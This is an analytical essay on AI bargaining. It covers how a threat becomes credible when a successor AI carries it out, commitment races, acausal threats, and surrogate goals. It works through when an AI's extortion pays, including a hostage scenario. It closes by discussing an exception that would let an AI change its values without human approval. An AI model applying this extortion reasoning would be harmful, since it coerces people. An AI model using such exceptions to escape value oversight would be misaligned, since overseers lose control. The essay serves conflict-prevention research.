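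Economists have formalised this argument. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, including markets in which firms choose quantities or prices, a small cost of observing a commitment makes it worth no more than a hidden one. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a contrary case in a contest where the second mover can pay for a more precise signal and randomising preserves the full value of commitment.

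The threat in the running example works like Pelosse's contest. If inspecting lowers the target's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the threatener builds an executor 99% of the time, and the target inspects 10% of the time and otherwise concedes without looking. The threatener still gains 9 on average, so the small loss from inspecting doesn't protect the target.

The target is protected if the threatener is certain that the target won't look. The threatener then has no reason to commit, like Schelling's kidnapper who can't reach the family, and the target can safely refuse. In this example, the target loses 10 by being able to look.

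This defence has to work before the threatener commits. Leskelä notes that a threatener could still commit while the target ignores it, though that would be unwise. If the threatener has already committed, the target loses 40 by refusing. A target that initially thinks execution is more than 25% likely will concede without inspecting anything.

Leskelä makes an exception for simple destructive devices. A missile on a launcher in plain view is a clear threat even if the target doesn't cooperate. Secrecy can remove this advantage, and Leskelä finds it inexplicable that the Soviets said so little to outsiders about their automatic retaliation system. A successor with judgement is much easier to ignore, because the evidence about it might consist of training records, test results and arguments about its design, which the target would have to study before being frightened by them.

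### Committing in stages through a successor

In DiGiovanni's (2026) *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, both sides have more to do before bargaining starts. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each ends up committed to a program that determines what the AI demands and what it does if bargaining fails. Bargaining begins at time T, when each AI first knows exactly which program the other has committed to.

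Before T, an AI can think, develop new abilities, open or close channels of information, or commit to part of its program. It can make a partial commitment by handing the remaining decisions to a successor. Alice might train the successor to follow a particular decision theory, or give it a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what Alice really values. This lets her make some commitments early and leave the details until she knows more.

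A threatener could use this flexibility, but the target would then have less evidence of what the successor will do. For example, the target could not tell which policy the successor's starting beliefs favoured just from proof that the successor follows updateless decision theory.

In the model, Alice may also have a reason to close a channel. Suppose she wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. Bob might meanwhile commit to high demands, hoping she will adjust to them. She closes the channel to try to show him that she can't be influenced. DiGiovanni warns that Bob might do the same, and both may then lock in incompatible demands. This can happen in the model because the AIs need not have accurate beliefs about each other or reach an equilibrium.

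It assumes that every commitment is fully credible. DiGiovanni expects real commitments to be less credible than that, but doubts that this would qualitatively change the most promising ways of preventing AI conflict. That may well be right for choosing among broad measures, but it helps much less in judging a particular threat, where a target concedes if it thinks the threat is 30% likely to be carried out and refuses if it thinks the chance is 20%.

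### Predicting a successor from out of reach

DiGiovanni defines credibility relative to whoever needs to be convinced, so a commitment that nobody else needs to see is automatically credible. DiGiovanni's example is an AI that commits to cooperating with distant agents because it expects its own choice to make similar choices by others more likely. This reasoning is harder to apply to an acausal threat, which still has to convince its target. The threatener's decision may be evidence that agents like it also make threats, but the target is in the opposite position, and similar reasoning may lead it to resist threats.

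In the hostage case, the distant civilisation can't inspect the AI or its successor, so it has to estimate the chance of harm by reasoning alone. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI in this position would adopt the policy of harming its captives after a refusal, and a 40% chance that the successor would then carry the policy out. It therefore puts the chance that refusing would lead to harm at 20%, and with the running figures it refuses.

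Suppose this AI works hard on its successor and raises the real chance that the threat is carried out from 40% to 99%. If the civilisation could predict that, its overall estimate would rise from 20% to about 50%, and it would concede. But the civilisation is reasoning about AIs of this general kind, so its estimate stays at 20% however well this one has done. It is like a program whose belief is the same whatever its opponent submits, so the AI's extra work is wasted.

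How accurate the estimate could be for a particular AI depends on who is predicting. An alien civilisation would know nothing about the AI's origins. The descendants of humans in another branch of a quantum multiverse would share its history until the branches split, and might have archived the weights of its early ancestors. They could study those models, but not the successors that the AI designed after the split, which are the ones that would have to act. Even with good records, a civilisation can't predict in detail the actions of successors more capable than itself.

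An imperfect prediction can support a threat. Suppose building an executor reduces an updateless AI's payoff by 1, and the civilisation concedes exactly when it predicts execution. The policy of building and executing is then worthwhile if the prediction is right more than about 59% of the time, the same cut-off as for the noisy report. But that accuracy has to come from distinguishing AIs that would execute from those that wouldn't. If 90% of such AIs never execute, a civilisation that always predicts "no execution" is right 90% of the time and gives none of them a reason to threaten.

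The distant target civilisation can also avoid learning of the threat by not working out what the AI would do, since it sees no launcher that would make it consider the question. The AI has to guess from the same distance whether the civilisation ever did this reasoning. If it wrongly guesses that the civilisation did, it harms its captives to support a threat that nobody has considered.

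## Working out what an unreliable threat is worth

A target may be better off conceding even if the successor will probably never act. The choice depends on how much more likely the successor is to harm a target that refuses than one that concedes, and on how bad the harm would be.

### When conceding is the better choice

Take a risk-neutral target, one that compares its options only by their average outcome. If it refuses, harm follows with probability q, so it loses 40q on average. If it concedes, it hands over 10 and still loses another 40f on average, because f is the chance that the harm comes anyway. It does better to concede when 40q is more than 10 + 40f. For any threat, the rule is:

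(q − f) × harm > cost of conceding

With the running figures, q − f has to exceed 0.25. Earlier sections set the threshold at 25% by assuming that a target is safe if it concedes.

A commitment with a 1% risk of loss at each of 100 handovers gives a q of about 0.366.

| q | f | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.366 | 0 | 14.6 | 10 | Concede |
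| 0.366 | 0.05 | 14.6 | 12 | Concede |
| 0.366 | 0.15 | 14.6 | 16 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.80 | 40 | 42 | Refuse |

In the second row, the successor lets nearly two-thirds of refusals go unpunished, and the threat still works. In the last row, it punishes every refusal, but the threat fails because conceding does too little to reduce the target's risk of punishment. Raising f by one percentage point weakens the threat exactly as much as lowering q by one point. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro make a similar point about states in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, arguing that scholars have concentrated on whether threats are credible and neglected the assurance that a target will be spared if it complies.

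An executor that is more likely to harm targets that refuse may also be more likely to harm targets that concede. Schelling (1980) gives the example of a guard dog that becomes more likely to bite innocent passers-by as it becomes more likely to bite trespassers. If an executor harms conceding targets a fifth as often as refusing ones, q has to exceed 0.31 for the threat to work. If it harms them three-quarters as often, even a q of 1 isn't enough.

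In Schelling's formula, such accidents do not change the minimum q. That is right for a gun that goes off before a burglar has had a chance to comply, because the burglar runs that risk whatever he would have decided. But an accident that can happen after the target concedes gives the target a reason not to concede.

### What the threatener stands to gain

The threatener spends 1 on the executor in every case. It gains 10 from a target that concedes, less an average of 2f for harm its executor does anyway, and it loses an average of 2q on a target that refuses. If s is the share of targets that concede, its average profit is:

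s(10 − 2f) − (1 − s)2q − 1

The threat is profitable if the share s is above (1 + 2q) / (10 − 2f + 2q). With f at 0.05, this threshold is about 0.16 when q is 0.366 and about 0.25 when q is 1. A threatener with the less reliable executor can therefore tolerate more refusals, because it often avoids the losses it would incur by punishing them. Schelling points out that a threatener incurs a loss when the threat fails, whereas someone who makes a promise has to give something up when it succeeds.

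This comparison holds s fixed, but s normally depends on q. Suppose 80% of targets ignore every threat, the other 20% follow the concession rule, and f is zero. With a q of 1, the threatener loses 0.6 on average. With a q of 0.3, the same 20% still concede, and it gains 0.52. With a q of 0.2, nobody concedes, and it loses 1.4. Schelling describes a similar population of burglars, some of whom steal for money and respond to the risk of punishment, while others steal for fun and don't. If targets instead differed by degrees, the threatener would lose some concessions with every drop in q, and an unreliable executor would be less advantageous.

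Someone assessing a threat therefore can't dismiss it by arguing that nobody would make one with such an unreliable successor, because an unreliable successor may be the only kind worth having when most targets are stubborn.

### Leaving the outcome to chance

Schelling thought that a threatener normally has to say it will act. If it says only that it may act, it admits that it still has a choice, and the target can guess that it will choose not to because acting would also harm the threatener. He made an exception for cases where the threatener doesn't fully control the final decision. During the Cold War, neither side could be sure of keeping a limited war limited, so starting one created a risk of general war even if both governments were determined to avoid it.

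So it matters why a successor has a q of 0.366. If copying errors may already have destroyed the commitment, nobody can influence the outcome, much as in Schelling's exception. But if the commitment is intact and the successor is likely to reconsider it after a refusal, the target can try to influence that decision by offering the successor something to stand down or by making the harm more difficult to carry out. The same estimate of q then overstates the danger to a resourceful target.

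A deliberate lottery doesn't solve the credibility problem either. A threatener might promise to draw a number if the target refuses, and to do the harm if a particular number comes up. But once the target has refused, the threatener would rather skip the draw, so it has to bind itself to the lottery just as it would to a guaranteed punishment.

Schelling also argued that a threat of this kind still works after it has been ignored, because someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe. That is true if the odds are known, but the target of an AI's threat is usually unsure of them. Suppose the target thinks there is an even chance that the successor has lost the commitment completely, and otherwise expects the successor to punish 73% of refusals. The target's estimate of q is then about 0.37. If it refuses once and nothing happens, its estimate falls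 to about 0.16, so it should refuse the next demand too.

Some threats put both sides at risk as soon as they begin. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates to a dangerous speed to make the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker understands what the driver wants. An AI that tried to frighten a target by handing its weapons to a successor it couldn't predict would take a similar risk from the moment of the handover.

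### Whether poor successors lead to greater harms

By the concession rule, a threatener can make up for a small q − f by threatening something worse. The harm has to exceed 32 when q − f is 0.316, 200 when it is 0.05, and 1,000 when it is 0.01. Schelling noted that a threat that is bigger than necessary is no worse for the threatener if it succeeds. But he saw good reasons for moderation, because the threat may fail, leaving the threatener to suffer the consequences of carrying it out, or it may go off by accident. Equipment for a bigger threat may also cost more, although sometimes it costs less, as when grenades are cheaper than tear gas.

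When a threatener has a poor successor, the loss from carrying out the harm restrains it less than it seems to. In the running example, the threatener's loss is 5% of the harm done. Suppose this stays true at any scale and f is zero. The smallest harm that works is 10/q, so the threatener loses 0.5 on average from a refused threat, whatever q is. Halving q doubles the harm it has to threaten but also halves how often the successor carries it out.

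False execution is a stronger limit. If the executor carries out the threat with probability q = 0.06 after a refusal and f = 0.05 after a concession, the harm has to exceed 1,000 for the threat to work, and the threatener loses 50 by inflicting it. The threatener's average loss from carrying out the threat is then 3 per refusal and 2.5 per concession. The target would still face an average loss of 50 after conceding, so it might spend heavily on destroying the executor first. If f is as high as q, no amount of harm will make the threat work.

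A larger harm may also reduce q. The successor described earlier, which values keeping its word at 5, will give up 2 to carry out a harm of 40 but won't give up 10 to carry out a harm of 200.

In the hostage case, the captives can do little to increase the resources the AI needs to harm them, so this need may restrain the AI very little. Its inability to observe the distant civilisation's answer restrains it more. If the AI guesses the answer correctly 60% of the time and always acts on its guess, q is 0.6 and f is 0.4, so the harm has to exceed 50. If its guesses are no better than chance, q equals f, and the threat gives the civilisation no reason to concede, however great the harm.

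### When both sides try to commit

Economists have studied unreliable commitments mainly in bargaining. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) modelled two sides that each first try to commit to a demand and later choose whether to back down. The penalty for backing down is random, and is occasionally so high that it rules out any compromise. If such high penalties are fairly unlikely, both sides make aggressive, incompatible demands, each hoping that only the other will be able to back down. Sometimes neither can, and they reach no agreement.

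Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008, which Miettinen explains in a chapter of *Bargaining* (2022), edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman. In their model, attempting a commitment slightly reduces a side's payoff and succeeds only some of the time. The only equilibrium is for both sides to try to commit to taking everything. A side whose opponent is trying to take everything has little to lose from conflict, so attempting a commitment of its own looks attractive.

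Suppose the two sides would otherwise split the prize equally. If each side's attempt to commit independently succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time and destroy the prize, so each side gets 9.5% of it on average. If each attempt succeeds 36.6% of the time, they destroy the prize only 13% of the time, and each side gets about 43%. The less reliable commitments waste less here, but both sides still do worse than if neither had tried.

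*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) describes two sides that each commit to a share and can later revoke that commitment at a cost. The model's unique equilibrium avoids conflict, and each side's share increases with its own marginal cost of revoking. A successor with a low marginal cost of revoking would therefore win less for its maker than one with a high marginal cost.

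A commitment device that rarely works can still affect a deal. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur gives the example of the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who insisted in May 2015 that his government would not back down on pensions or labour law, then accepted pension cuts and labour market reforms in July. In Tatur's model, both sides try to commit even though they will probably be free to compromise later. Even as both sides' chances of success approach zero, how they split the prize depends on the ratio of those chances, so a side whose device works 3% of the time has an advantage over one whose device works 1% of the time.

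These models describe two AIs dividing a resource better than they describe extortion. In the models, both sides lose the prize if they fail to agree, but when a target refuses a threat, nothing happens unless someone does the harm. With the running figures and a q of 0.03, the target loses 1.2 on average by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the models that such a threat will also extract something.

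Commitments can also decay during a dispute. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that decay at random and lets a side whose commitment has decayed make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait, and they agree when one side's commitment decays. Faster decay makes the terms more equal. If a threat has no deadline, a target facing a successor that changes often may likewise gain by stalling.

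It is uncertain how far real bargainers behave like this. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, found that people who could commit before an ultimatum game used the advantage, but less than theory predicts. Their subjects were human, so AI systems might exploit the advantage more fully.

### Refusing every threat

A target that follows the concession rule can be exploited by anyone who can raise q − f above 0.25. It might do better to refuse all threats, regardless of q, and let threateners find this out before they commit. If nobody ever concedes, a threatener loses 1 + 2q on average, so it has no reason to make a threat.

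*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about superintelligent AI, illustrates this with a story. In 2050, people living in a utopia simulate histories that went worse than their own and discover an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI tells them that some version of it elsewhere will simulate them and torture them if they don't make paperclips. They check its code, see that the threat is sincere, and give in. The post proposes that, before running any simulation, they bind themselves never to concede and to retaliate with half of any harm done to them. An AI that predicted this would see that threatening them could only leave it with fewer paperclips.

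The policy can work without being perfectly reliable. If f is 0.05, the threat becomes unprofitable when the target refuses more than about 75% of the time for a q of 1, or about 84% of the time for a q of 0.366. A target therefore has to refuse more consistently to deter a threatener with a worse successor. If the target is itself an AI, its policy also has to survive its own handovers. If each handover has a 0.1% chance of losing the policy, the chance that the target still refuses drops below 84% after about 180 handovers.

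This policy, like refusing to look at a threat, has to take effect before the threatener commits. It also fails if the threatener wrongly believes the target will give in.

The post's author later identified another problem and called it potentially fatal. Suppose the target makes one exception and yields to any threatener that committed itself without knowing about the exception. The target might do this to avoid being punished, reasoning that the exception can't encourage threateners that don't know about it. But a threatener that blindly turns itself into what the post calls a "rock with an ultimatum" then wins, which restores the incentive to commit early.

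A commenter replied that refusing such a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If threateners regularly hid behind executors that couldn't negotiate, targets would come to suspect and refuse all such executors. So a threatener can't escape a target's policy just by handing the threat to a successor that can't negotiate. The author thought the commenter's account might be better, but was less sure that such disputes would end fairly. The reply also depends on the threatener predicting the target's suspicion, which a simple or careless threatener may not do.

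### Racing to commit first

Two agents that both understand the value of committing first may hurry to do so. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a danger for consequentialists, which choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat however the threat came about, and makes threats itself when it expects to benefit. An agent loses the race if it learns of another's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment is earlier in clock time.

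Kokotajlo mainly worries that hurrying leaves too little time to think. Two AIs might each resolve to punish bullying but use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. One objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies, in part, that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code. That is plausible if the commitment is a fixed rule, but much less so if a successor has to use judgement to carry it out, which raises the question of what happens to the race when commitments may not hold.

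The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, gives an example in its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and each lock has the same chance of holding, independent of the other. If neither lock holds, the successors split the resource equally. If only one holds, the bound successor gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both hold, the successors fight and get nothing.

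| Chance that a lock holds | Gain from locking if the other AI hasn't | Loss from locking if the other AI has | Locking pays if the chance that the other has locked is below | Chance of a fight if both lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 40 | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 100% | 4% |

Unreliable successors reduce the expected gain from committing first, but they reduce the expected harm from a collision even faster. An AI with unreliable successors is therefore more willing to risk a lock. If each AI locks just often enough to leave the other indifferent between locking and not locking, the two effects cancel exactly, and the AIs fight 4% of the time in every row. So unreliable commitments don't necessarily make the race safer.

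The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each AI may prefer a demand that it can't withdraw. If one AI tried to avoid the collision by promising to withdraw its demand when the other made an incompatible one, the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

It may help more if the second side sees the first side's attempt to commit before making its own. Miettinen's chapter in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman describes work by Li, and by Chung and Wood, in which this leads the first side to ask for less, so that the second has too much to lose by risking a counter-commitment. The second side has to see exactly how much the first demanded, but it doesn't have to know whether the commitment succeeded. Uncertainty about whether a successor will carry out a threat therefore need not prevent a peaceful outcome, as long as the other side can see exactly what the successor's maker demands.

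*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents are in no great hurry to commit, because an agent mainly has to commit before it examines the other's commitment, and it can delay examining it. The post also suggests punishing in proportion to the overlap between demands. If both sides demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, which is still better than nothing. The successors would have to measure the overlap and stop punishing at the right point, so the scheme depends as much on their rarely punishing wrongly or too much as on their willingness to punish.

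### Making failed threats less harmful

Because threats will sometimes fail, some proposals aim to make the failures less harmful. One is the surrogate goal, a decoy for threats, which Baumann proposed in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned.

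In the running example, suppose the target builds a successor that regards the burning of a certain pile of the threatener's money as a loss of 40. The threatener can now threaten to burn that money instead of threatening the original harm. The successor is just as likely to concede, so the threatener prefers the new threat if burning the money costs slightly less than 2. With q at 0.366, this switch reduces the target's average loss from a refusal, measured by its original goals, from 14.6 to zero.

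The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a change of this kind a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies. Simulated conflict is another example of a safe Pareto improvement. Two AIs bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and abide by the result. They may also agree to fight less destructively. For example, if one side demands half the influence over a future AI's values, and the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if refused, they could agree beforehand not to use the device in any conflict that follows.

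These schemes need trustworthy successors, just as threats do. A threatener will burn money only if it believes the target's successor will take the loss seriously. An AI that loses a simulated war has to hand over what it lost, even though it might then prefer to fight a real one. The target also needs its successor to keep caring about the original goals, because a successor that cared only about burning money would do a poor job of protecting them.

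The main objection is that agents with this protection will bargain harder. Judged by its original goals, the target loses nothing by refusing a surrogate threat and loses 10 by conceding, so it would like its successor to refuse every time. A threatener that expects this will go back to threatening the original harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for ways to show that an agent's demands are no higher than they would have been if the other side had declined to take part. This is difficult because inspecting the agent's present code may not show what it would have done in that other situation.

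One possible answer is that the target adopts the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The successor then sets its own policy, and since it minds the money being burned, it has no reason to be reckless. But this works only if the target hands over the relevant decisions completely and doesn't first build a more stubborn successor because it expects the surrogate goal to protect it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann also raises the problem of private information. If the target doesn't know how attractive the original threat is to the threatener, it may choose a surrogate that the threatener has no reason to prefer.

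The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such schemes by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. Each successor would have to inherit this exception intact.
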